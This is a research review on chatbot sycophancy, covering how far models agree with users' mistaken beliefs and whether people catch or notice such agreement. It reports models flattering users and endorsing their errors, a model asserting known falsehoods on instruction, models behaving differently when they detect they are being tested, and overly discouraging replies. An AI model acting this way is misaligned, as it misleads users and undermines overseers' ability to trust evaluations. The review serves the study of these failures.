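Users also reveal beliefs through what they take for granted. Sharma and colleagues asked the assistants to analyse famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet, using only poems that the assistants could attribute correctly when asked. The assistants often analysed the poem as the named poet's work without mentioning the mistake. A user who makes this mistake has not asked whether her belief is true, so she may not notice that the assistant has endorsed it.

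The wording of a question can reveal a user's opinion even when she doesn't state it. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change. They add that a user's position can also emerge gradually over a conversation, so a late question may look neutral on its own even though earlier messages strongly suggest which answer she would like. An objection such as "Are you sure?" also shows which answer she doubts.

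Some assistants keep notes on what a user has told them and add those notes to later chats. A model that has learned to agree could respond to a remembered opinion as it would to one stated in the current message. A user who hides her opinion to get an honest answer, as Prendergast's boss could, may not get one if she told the chatbot her opinion last month.

There is little evidence on how much memory matters. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. Its first response to the episode included plans for more personalisation, to let users choose among several default personalities. That might reduce sycophancy for people who ask for blunt answers and increase it for people who ask for supportive ones.

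### Sycophancy in current models

Companies still train models on people's choices. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says that the company pays crowd workers for "preference selection" among other tasks. Sycophancy has nevertheless declined by the companies' own measures. In 2025, OpenAI reported significant advances in minimising it with GPT-5. Anthropic reported that its 2025 Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. In June 2026, it said that Claude Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" on Sonnet 4.6.

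These statements compare each model with an older one, so a user cannot learn from them how often the model will wrongly agree with her. A score that is 80 percent lower could mean a fall from 50 percent of conversations to 10, or from 5 to 1. Comparing companies is even harder. Batzner and colleagues identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy, and found that none of this research checked whether people would perceive the answers as sycophantic.

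Companies also differ in how prominently they discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven most important things to know about the model's safety. These include its hacking ability, its resistance to manipulation and whether the company can monitor its reasoning, but not sycophancy.

Less agreement does not always mean better answers. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses than its predecessor, meaning replies that were excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A less sycophantic model may also still be dishonest under other kinds of pressure. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt told it to, if it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. This pressure comes from the business that set up the chatbot, and the cause looks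 more like instruction following than seeking the user's approval.

Models may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated audit, Anthropic found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model contradicts users more readily when it detects a test, its audit scores will understate how often it agrees with them in ordinary conversations.

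## Do users catch an AI's errors less often when the errors confirm their view?

Users rarely give up a wrong answer after an AI has agreed with it, and they resist most advice that wrongly contradicts them. In that sense, they catch errors less often when the errors confirm their view. But someone who already believes a falsehood might well have kept believing it without an AI, so these results do not show that agreement makes people less watchful. An experiment could test this by comparing how users respond to correct and incorrect AI statements, both when the statements agree with them and when they disagree. None of the experiments described here includes all four combinations.

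### The four-cell test

Researchers would ask people a question, such as which planet has the most known moons. The answer is Saturn, but some people will say Jupiter. An AI would then tell a random half of them that the answer is Saturn and the other half that it is Jupiter.

| User's first answer | AI says Saturn (true) | AI says Jupiter (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn | Confirms a true belief | Contradicts a true belief |
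| Jupiter | Contradicts a false belief | Confirms a false belief |

The researchers would count how often people reject the AI's statement in each condition. If the argument about sycophancy is right, people should reject the false statement less often when it confirms their answer. As in the studies of headlines, the true statements help distinguish good judgement from general suspicion.

Comparing the two kinds of error would still be unfair, because the people who hear them differ in what they know about planets as well as in whether the AI agreed with them. Everyone who hears the contradicting error has already answered correctly, while everyone who hears the confirming error has answered incorrectly.

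A third answer would solve this problem. The AI could tell half of the people who chose Jupiter that they are right and tell the other half that the answer is Uranus. Both groups start out wrong and hear something false, but only one hears agreement. If more people in the Uranus group switch to Saturn, the correct answer, the AI's agreement or disagreement must have made the difference. Another group could answer again without hearing from the AI, which would show whether agreement discourages people from reconsidering or disagreement prompts them to. The researchers would have to look at final answers, since a person who is sure of Jupiter will reject Uranus without knowing the correct answer.

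Research on misinformation already uses part of this design. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) uses both real and fake news stories, and each kind includes some that suit the reader's politics and some that oppose them. Participants were already critical of fake stories that opposed their politics, so fact-checkers' warnings had more false beliefs to correct about fake stories that suited them.

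Research on AI advice usually leaves out cases where the AI agrees with the user. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the standard measures, which count how often people switch to the AI's answer or keep their own when the two differ. When the answers match, a researcher cannot tell whether the user relied on the AI or reached the same conclusion independently. Leaving these cases out makes sense when measuring reliance, but it also leaves out every AI error that confirms the user's view.

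Studies that deliberately expose people to AI mistakes tend not to test whether people catch fewer errors when the errors confirm their view. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares such studies by how they introduced the errors, what warnings they gave, and whether they examined scepticism, checking or reliance, but not by whether the errors confirmed users' views.

### Novices with a sycophantic chatbot

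Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested what happens when a chatbot agrees with people's mistakes during a practical task. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning, but were not experts, to repair two short programs. One program trained a model to predict who earns a high income, and the other to predict which wines are good. The researchers had planted four conceptual mistakes in each.

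For each program, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the model with a chatbot's help. They used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, both running on GPT-4.1. A separate copy of GPT-4.1 read each message and listed the student's likely beliefs and misconceptions. The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to affirm those beliefs, even flawed ones, and never to correct them. The other chatbot received the same list without that instruction, and it tended to correct misconceptions unprompted.

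With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49 percent of the improvement they would have made by fixing all the planted mistakes. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5 percent, which was not distinguishable from zero.

The students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The less sycophantic chatbot moved their ratings towards the truth on statements they had initially got wrong, while the sycophantic one had no clear effect on those ratings. Neither chatbot clearly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already right. The number of correct beliefs did not differ reliably between the chatbots, so they differed mainly in their effect on how sure students were.

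Students with more chatbot experience seemed less affected by sycophancy. In the researchers' statistical model, sycophancy lowered the final ratings by about 22 points among students who used chatbots less, but by only about 4 among heavy users. The comparison is based on only 24 participants.

Bo and colleagues counted a student as over-relying on the chatbot when she asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed it, and she then made a conceptually wrong change to the program. An overview diagram reports over-reliance in 47.4 percent of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3 percent with the other. These percentages are probably shares of students' working time, because the analysis measured over-reliance that way and its test result fits them. They do not mean that students missed 47.4 percent of the chatbot's errors.

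One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a misconception and received code that had nothing to do with the real problem. The student took the confirmation as a sign of being on the right track, then spent several more messages trying to make the code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

This experiment shows that a chatbot that confirms misconceptions can ruin a novice's work, but not that confirmation makes errors harder to catch, because the two chatbots also differed in the quality of their advice. An AI judge compared their answers to 80 questions based on misconceptions and rated the sycophantic chatbot's answer more accurate 23 percent of the time and the other chatbot's 68 percent. On open questions without misconceptions, the figures were much closer, at 45 and 52.5 percent.

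Students asked the two chatbots questions based on misconceptions about equally often, and acted on their advice about equally often. They could have trusted both chatbots equally but received worse advice from one. The definition of over-reliance also widens the gap between the chatbots, because it requires the chatbot to confirm a misconception. The less sycophantic chatbot seldom did that, so students had few chances to over-rely on it.

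A fairer comparison would use equally bad advice in both cases. Suppose a student working on the income model wrongly suspects that she needs to rescale the data. The chatbot could agree, or it could tell her to change the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. Neither change is likely to help. If students recognized the second suggestion as bad more often than the first, the quality of the advice couldn't explain the difference, and the most likely cause would be the chatbot's agreement.

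Bo and colleagues also report that 71 percent of students did not notice the sycophancy. Of these 17 students, 12 noticed no difference between the chatbots and 5 noticed only unrelated differences, such as formatting or tone. The other 7 described a difference in agreeableness or in how many new ideas the chatbots offered. A student could notice that a chatbot was agreeable without noticing that its advice was wrong. Students also had only about 15 minutes with each chatbot.

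One student in the experiment also made the opposite mistake. The student believed that the income model was not overfitting, or learning its training examples too closely, and told the less sycophantic chatbot so. The chatbot correctly disagreed, but the student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it.

A larger study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), compared four chatbots that differed greatly in accuracy under pressure. It measured users' ratings, opinions and writing, but it also did not measure whether they caught errors.

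### When an AI repeats a first judgement

Medical researchers often ask people for a diagnosis, show them an AI's answer and let them decide again. The first diagnosis records what each person believed beforehand, which Bo and colleagues' analysis of errors measured only indirectly.

In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people without medical training read descriptions of symptoms and chose among three diagnoses. A recorded voice then recommended a diagnosis and gave a short reason. The researchers had scripted the voice to confirm the participant's choice in half of the trials and contradict it in the rest. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of the 324 trials in which the voice contradicted them and in 1.2 percent of the 324 in which it agreed.

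The researchers were not doctors and had not had the cases medically checked, so nobody scored the diagnoses as right or wrong. The experiment therefore compares agreement with disagreement, but not correct diagnoses with incorrect ones. It still implies that participants kept almost every mistake the voice confirmed. If only a quarter of the first choices were wrong, the voice confirmed about 81 mistakes, and participants abandoned at most 4 of them.

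The study had no comparison group that heard no recommendation. Most people in such a group would presumably have stuck with their first choice too, so the 1.2 percent does not show that agreement stopped anyone from correcting a mistake. Other results are better evidence that agreement had an effect. Participants became more confident after the voice agreed with them, while their confidence barely changed after it disagreed. They also took longer to decide after a disagreement, as the plausibility check predicts, although choosing whether to switch would also take time.

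Older studies with professionals found the same preference for agreement. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) asked mental-health professionals and students for a preliminary diagnosis and then showed them a mock AI recommendation. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues report that participants trusted the recommendation more and accepted it more often when it matched their diagnosis. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) add in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that psychologists who rated their expertise higher were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their opinion. These results concern acceptance of advice in general, not specifically of false advice.

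Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again with an AI's figure in front of them. When the AI's figure was close to an expert's own flawed estimate, the expert's final answer was more likely to align with it, and experts became more confident when the AI agreed with them. The researchers call this false confirmation, a term they take from Rosenbacke, who had studied doctors assessing the risk of recurring ear infections. In that study, almost no doctor revised a wrong decision after an AI confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

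Some of the alignment that Rosbach and colleagues found may simply come from pathologists repeating their first estimates. A pathologist who ignored the AI would still finish close to its figure if her first estimate was already close to it. This would not explain the finding that experts weighed agreeing and disagreeing suggestions differently.

The experts made half of the estimates under time pressure, which the researchers expected to make false confirmation worse. When hurried, they relied more on the AI overall, but whether it agreed with them mattered less. This result is closer to Porot and Mandelbaum's theory, which predicts that distracted people accept claims of every kind, than to Mercier's expectation that they become more stubborn. However, this was one small experiment on an unusual task, and being hurried is not quite the same as being distracted.

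Another older experiment, also described by Rosbach and colleagues, avoids the main problem with the chatbot comparison in *Invisible Saboteurs*. It used two AI systems that were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. People agreed more with the system whose errors resembled human ones, which suggests that users are less likely to catch an error they might have made themselves. But people would agree with that system more often even if they ignored its advice, because they would make some of the same mistakes on their own.

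### When an AI contradicts a right answer

People also accept AI errors that conflict with their own view. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 32 clinicians to listen to recordings of patients' voices and choose the likely cause of hoarseness from seven categories. One to two weeks later, they saw their first answer again, with the category an AI had chosen and its reasons.

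In 102 cases, a clinician had answered correctly and the AI then gave a wrong category. Clinicians switched to the AI's wrong answer in 24 of these cases (23.5 percent). Accuracy still rose overall, from 49.8 to 56.8 percent, as 99 answers changed from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong. Some of these changes may have come from hearing the recordings a second time.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar rate across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, recognising deepfakes and judging news headlines. When an AI wrongly contradicted a correct first answer, people accepted the error about 20 percent of the time. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time. Most of the data come from experiments published between 2019 and 2022, which used much weaker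 AI than people use now.

These two percentages imply a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a threshold of about +0.6. People were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad when it contradicted them, and they avoided most of the bad advice by rejecting most contradicting advice, good or bad. Gawronski and colleagues found a similar threshold for political headlines that went against the reader's views, but the tasks are too different for the match to mean much.

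Berger and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of which AI errors people accept. The AI was wrong in 23 of every 100 cases. In about 13 of these it contradicted a correct first answer, which leaves about 10 in which the person had made the same mistake. They assume in their model that nobody changes an answer after the AI agrees with it. On that assumption, people would accept between 2 and 3 of the contradicting errors and all 10 of the confirming ones, so about four in five of the accepted errors would confirm what the person already thought.

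None of these AI systems tailored its answers to agree with anyone, so errors that confirm a person's view can be common even without sycophancy. One reason is that people and AI tend to struggle with the same cases. When an AI wrongly contradicted someone's correct answer, another person who had not seen the AI's answer avoided the same mistake only 47 percent of the time. A sycophantic chatbot would add to these shared mistakes by repeating users' errors that an honest one would have corrected.

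People seem to accept many more wrong answers when they see the AI's answer before committing to their own. In an older study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues attached a deliberately wrong AI suggestion to 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that the wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers.

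A recent trial that planted no errors found something similar. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised their overall accuracy from 83.2 to 91.7 percent. But when its prediction was wrong, their final diagnosis was right in only 26 of about 120 readings (21.7 percent). The cases the AI got wrong were probably harder than average, so the pathologists might have got many of them wrong without it.

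These two studies did not show people an earlier answer of their own that the AI could contradict. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel likewise found that people resist others' estimates less when they have not yet formed an opinion. A stated opinion may therefore protect people against errors that contradict it, and this protection seems to grow with confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which an AI's answer differed from a participant's. The surer participants were of their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after the researchers controlled for who was right.

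Someone who asks a chatbot a question without any view of the answer has no belief that could help them notice an error, and none for the chatbot to confirm. The fourth claim in the argument, that users miss errors more often when the errors confirm their view, therefore applies mainly to people who already have an opinion. Confidence helps these people reject errors that contradict their true beliefs, but it also makes them more likely to reject corrections of their false ones.

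### Slant that suits the reader

Researchers can also use political slant to test whether people overlook faults that favor their own views. A slanted sentence can be true, but readers can miss the slant just as they can miss an error.

Hinterreiter (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, asked 214 people to mark the biased words in short news statements from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. People did worse when a statement's slant suited their own politics, and this was the strongest predictor of poor detection in the study. The study did not test chatbot output, but it scored detection word by word instead of asking people whether a text seemed fair.

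Here agreement reduced sensitivity, whereas in the headline studies it mainly changed the threshold. This may be because the tasks differ. Readers can judge a headline at a glance, but they have to search for biased words to mark them. Someone who agrees with a statement may stop searching sooner, like the students in Ditto and Lopez's experiment who did not retest a welcome result. If so, agreement could reduce error detection more in long chatbot answers than in single claims.

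Experiments with slanted AI have mostly tested whether it changes people's opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side of the debate. Fisher and colleagues (2025) had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions after talking to chatbots with a liberal or conservative bias. Both found that people's opinions shifted towards the AI's slant, and in Fisher and colleagues' study this happened even when the slant opposed the person's party. Neither study tested whether people caught false statements less often when the statements supported their views.

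*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) comes closer to the four-cell test. In the study, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot to check each one, and rated it again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1, searched left-wing or right-wing news sites, and had to begin with a verdict. Their verdicts were right for 80 to 91 percent of headlines, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline, so participants saw mistakes that nobody had planted.

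| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, experiment 1 | Change in trust, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (right) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | False (right) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |

Participants showed some resistance when a chatbot endorsed a false headline. Their trust in the headline rose less than half as much as when the chatbot endorsed a true one. They showed no such resistance when it called a true headline false, and their trust fell at least as much as when it correctly called a headline false. This difference may be partly because participants trusted true headlines more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall.

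The experiment included true and false headlines, right and wrong verdicts, and headlines close to or far from each participant's politics. But the main analysis by He and colleagues treats the verdict and the headline's political distance as separate influences, so it does not test whether people resisted a wrong verdict less when it supported a headline that suited them. Splitting the wrong verdicts this way would come close to comparing errors that confirm a user's view with errors that contradict it, although there may be too few wrong verdicts for a clear answer.

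Hou and colleagues' data could also help answer this question. Their clinicians chose from seven categories, so when a clinician and the AI were both wrong, their answers sometimes matched and sometimes differed. Comparing how often clinicians then found the right category in each case would repeat the Jupiter and Uranus test with real patients, but the study's main results group the answers by whether the AI was right.

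At least one planned study will test sycophancy with logic puzzles like those of Evans and colleagues. Pavlyk's *The "Double Bias" in Human-AI Interaction*, which describes the project at its pilot stage, proposes that 20 to 24 people discuss such puzzles with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that challenges their mistakes. The study will record participants thinking aloud, which may reveal whether agreement stops them from checking. But one chatbot will reinforce errors and the other will correct them, so a difference in final answers could again come from the quality of the advice.

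## Do users notice that a chatbot is agreeing or flattering?

Users can usually see that a chatbot agrees with them, but they seldom treat this as a reason to trust it less. In several experiments, people rated agreeable chatbots as fairer or more trustworthy than ones that challenged them. Heavy praise raises suspicion more often than agreement does, especially among onlookers.

Source vigilance could in principle make up for the weakness in content vigilance, because users can discount a chatbot's agreement, but only once they notice that it tends to agree.

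### What one conversation can show

Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that she thinks her landlord has 14 days to return her deposit, and it replies that she is right. She can see that it agrees with her, but not whether it would also have agreed with her neighbour, who thinks the limit is 30 days. An honest chatbot and a sycophantic one can give her the same answer and differ only in what they would have told him.

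Users can easily notice that a chatbot agrees with them, but to recognise the agreement as sycophantic, they have to guess how it would have answered in a different case. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) asks people to make this guess, using a questionnaire that includes the statement that the chatbot would have agreed even if the user had clearly been in the wrong. Most studies ask instead whether people trust a chatbot, find it objective or would use it again. The answers show how wary people are, but not what they have noticed.

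Users might notice praise more readily than agreement, at least if they don't already think their questions are brilliant. If the chatbot calls the tenant's question about a deposit brilliant, she can catch the flattery with a plausibility check, because she knows the question was ordinary. But agreement with her opinion doesn't conflict with what she believes.

### Agreeable chatbots seem fair

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the conditions. In the first experiment, three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate participants' views in one group and to question them in another, and gave it no special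 instructions in the third. A fourth group talked with a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used newer models from three companies.

People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. Yet both kinds based their responses on the participant's opinion, as instructed, so an impartial judge would have had reason to call both biased. The same validating chatbot would side with a supporter of gun control and then with an opponent, and both people would tend to call it unbiased.

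The third experiment separated the effects of validation and facts by having some chatbots validate or disagree without providing any facts. Validation made sycophantic chatbots enjoyable, but their one-sided choice of facts did more to strengthen people's opinions. A user who watches only for validation could therefore miss the one-sided facts that influence her opinions more.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the original poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people each sent a chatbot eight messages in a live chat about a real conflict of their own. The sycophantic chatbot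 endorsed users' behaviour about as often as leading commercial models do.

Participants rated the replies that took their side 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot's competence 6 to 8 percent more and its integrity 6 to 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more willing to return to it with similar questions. In the live chats, these gains were modest, about 0.4 to 0.6 points on seven-point scales, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if users had become suspicious.

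Many participants called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the chatbots had merely echoed the user's view. This impression may itself do harm, because in one of the experiments sycophancy did more to convince people that they were in the right if they saw the adviser as objective.

Participants were somewhat warier of advice when they knew it came from an AI. In the second experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants rated the adviser's integrity about 1.1 points higher than participants who knew they were reading an AI's reply. Yet replies that took the participant's side raised the same rating by about 0.7 points, when they should have made participants warier.

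### Does agreement earn trust, or does disagreement lose it?

Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots that approved of users' behaviour with chatbots that disapproved. They had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the gap in trust could come from approval raising trust or disapproval lowering it. When they tried neutral replies, participants often took them as approval.

Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one to avoid direct criticism, and a strongly sycophantic one to agree even at the expense of the facts. A baseline version, representing an ordinary chatbot, had no such instructions. On general knowledge questions asked without pressure, all four were right 53 or 54 percent of the time. They differed in a test of truthfulness in which a simulated user kept arguing for a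 wrong answer.

| Version | Still correct after pressure | Agreed with users' stated views on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 54.8% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 71.7% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | not given here |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 89.5% |

In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed three policies, such as a government ban on single-use plastics, with one of these chatbots. They rated the objective version lowest. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Compared with the baseline, it averaged 3.76 versus 4.41 for satisfaction and 3.73 versus 4.26 for trust.

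Participants did not rate either sycophantic version significantly differently from the baseline. If they had been good at spotting sycophancy, they should have trusted the strongly sycophantic version least. With only about 50 people per chatbot, though, the experiment could have missed a small difference. The baseline was also fairly sycophantic, which left less room for a difference.

These ratings do not show that people prefer false answers. Participants were discussing opinions, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in separate conversations that the participants never saw. The instructions also changed both the chatbot's tone and how much it agreed. Although the objective version was instructed to stay respectful, people may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement.

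Even so, the results suggest that disagreement hurts a chatbot more than extra agreement helps it. The honest stranger example showed the same asymmetry, so users may be using a rule that works well with honest sources.

Beyond a certain point, people like a chatbot less when it agrees with them more. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't, and for the more sycophantic chatbot the gap was 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, although that difference could be due to chance.

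Yu and Rau found a similar pattern with written replies to people in conflicts at work or in their personal lives. They wrote five versions of each reply: critical, neutral, mildly supportive, flattering and effusive. About 1,000 people rated the replies and, as intended, saw more sycophancy at each step. Trust and perceived competence were higher in the middle of the range than at the ends.

This helps to reconcile the experiments. People penalise a chatbot for criticising them and for fawning on them, but it can favour their side to some degree between those extremes without losing their trust. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to the level users like best. If so, user ratings will mostly help a company detect unusually heavy sycophancy. They may not help even with that, since OpenAI's user ratings did not reveal the problem with the GPT-4o update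 it later withdrew.

### What onlookers see

People are much better at recognising sycophancy when they read someone else's conversation and answer direct questions about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* tested this with conversations about moral and personal questions. The researchers had instructed some chatbots to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user. Each participant read one conversation and rated the chatbot on eight statements, such as whether it "showed excessive flattery".

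On average, 291 participants rated the agreeable chatbots 4.09 out of 5 for sycophancy and the challenging ones 2.70. The difference is 2.32 standard deviations (d = 2.32), which is very large for a psychology experiment. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen rating of an agreeable chatbot would be higher than one of a challenging chatbot about 95 percent of the time. A second experiment, with 295 new participants and different conversations, found a smaller but still large difference of 1.57 standard deviations, which lowers that figure to about 87 percent.

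The eight statements measure three qualities: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. The next table shows how well each quality distinguished the two kinds of chatbot in the first experiment, and how it correlated with trust in both experiments. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and a negative correlation means that people who saw more of the quality tended to trust the chatbot less.

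| Quality | Difference between chatbots (d) | Correlation with trust, first experiment | Correlation with trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 2.17 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.85 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Readers noticed agreement at least as well as flattery, but only flattery was correlated with lower trust. Readers who saw more agreement also found the chatbot more empathetic. These correlations do not prove that flattery caused the distrust, because a reader who disliked a chatbot for some other reason might have been quicker to call it a flatterer.

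The statements about agreement are also an easy test. They cover whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with the user's points or questioned their assumptions. A reader can answer all of these correctly without considering whether the agreement was deserved, and most of the conversations had no right answer to judge that by. The experiments therefore show that people can notice agreement, but not that they can tell whether it is sincere or sycophantic.

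Sycophancy is harder to notice for a user in the middle of a conversation than for these readers, because nobody asks her to rate the chatbot and she is usually thinking about her problem. In Bo and colleagues' programming experiment, 71 percent of students did not notice the sycophancy, and one student blamed being too absorbed in the task.

### How some users catch a chatbot out

Some users notice on their own that a chatbot is being sycophantic. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, dating from the second half of 2025. They read through this material to find out how people had come to see the chatbot as sycophantic.

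Stock phrases were one common clue. Users complained about replies that opened by calling a question perfect, fantastic or beautiful, and some also saw the usual closing offer of more help as an attempt to please. Others noticed that ChatGPT told them they were correct whenever they objected, although they knew they were not always correct.

Some users tested chatbots for sycophancy. One who relied on ChatGPT for a startup proposed ideas with weak business logic to see whether it would object, and it supported them all. Another pretended to be a different person. Others gave the same prompt to a rival chatbot or looked up the answer in a book. Several reworded a question and found that the answer changed to suit the wording.

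These tests work because they give the user a way to check the chatbot's agreement, which an ordinary conversation lacks. The startup founder who proposes a bad idea on purpose already knows it is bad, so he can recognize undeserved agreement. The user who pretends to be someone else changes the apparent opinion but not the facts. The tenant in the earlier example could start a new conversation and say she thinks the limit is 30 days. If the chatbot now agrees with that, at least one of its answers was wrong.

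None of these tests is conclusive. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question by chance, and a second chatbot may agree with the user for the same reason as the first. Agreement with one deliberately bad idea shows only that the chatbot can be too agreeable, not that its last answer was wrong. But a few such tests would give a user a reasonable idea of how much to trust the chatbot's agreement.

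The Reddit posts provide little evidence about how many users notice sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues searched for words such as "sycophantic", "flattery" and "praise", and users who never suspected ChatGPT of flattering them had no reason to post about it, so the posts came mostly from people who had noticed it. Reddit's users are also younger and more comfortable with technology than most people.

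Noticing sycophancy did not always lead to distrust. In rough counts based on emotional words, about 10 percent of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour, and about 9 percent expressed negative feelings. Some users valued the validation during a mental health crisis or a period of isolation. Others had learned to skip the compliments, though this does not remove sycophantic agreement from the rest of the answer.

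ChatGPT's encouragement convinced one user that a project would succeed. The user lost that confidence and abandoned the project after many people came to see the chatbot's people-pleasing as a deliberate design. The user seems to have learned about the flattery from the chatbot's reputation, which is how people often learn that a person is a flatterer. Abandoning the project may have been a new mistake, and the user was at least left uncertain, because the project might have been a good one.

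### Compliments can spoil agreement

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated agreement from praise by building four chatbots and having 224 people discuss self-driving cars with them. Two adapted to the participant's opinion and gave only arguments that supported it, while the other two always gave both sides. In each pair, one chatbot was complimentary and the other was neutral and professional.

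Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed by saying whether its replies felt artificial or insincere and whether it was pretending to please them. The table shows the average ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher means more authentic.

| Chatbot's manner | Adapted to the user's opinion | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

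Adapting to the user's opinion made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. People tended to trust a chatbot more when it seemed authentic, so in Sun and Wang's statistical model, these changes in perceived authenticity lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot and raised it in the neutral one. But people also felt less irritated by chatbots that adapted to them, and compliments made a chatbot seem more like a social companion, which was also associated with greater trust.

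Participants' comments suggest why the chatbot's manner mattered. Twenty-six of those who had talked to the complimentary, adapting chatbot expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Six participants welcomed the chatbot's agreement because they thought they had argued well. One of these six, who had talked to the neutral version, noticed that it agreed but mistakenly thought it was not programmed to, explaining that "I think I was making good points".

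The experiment is suggestive, but its main result is fragile. Each chatbot had only about 56 participants, and neither of the two differences in authenticity is clear on its own. Only the contrast between them was statistically significant. Participants also rated the complimentary chatbots as barely more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81), although the gap had been wider in a pretest. A difference in manner that participants hardly noticed seems unlikely to have reversed the effect of agreement.

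Cheng and colleagues found a similar result in their first experiment, which varied whether replies sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Taking the participant's side raised trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.6 points less when the reply sounded warm. This effect only just reached statistical significance, and the other ratings showed no similar effect. Still, two experiments on different subjects found that a friendly manner can reduce what a chatbot gains by agreeing.

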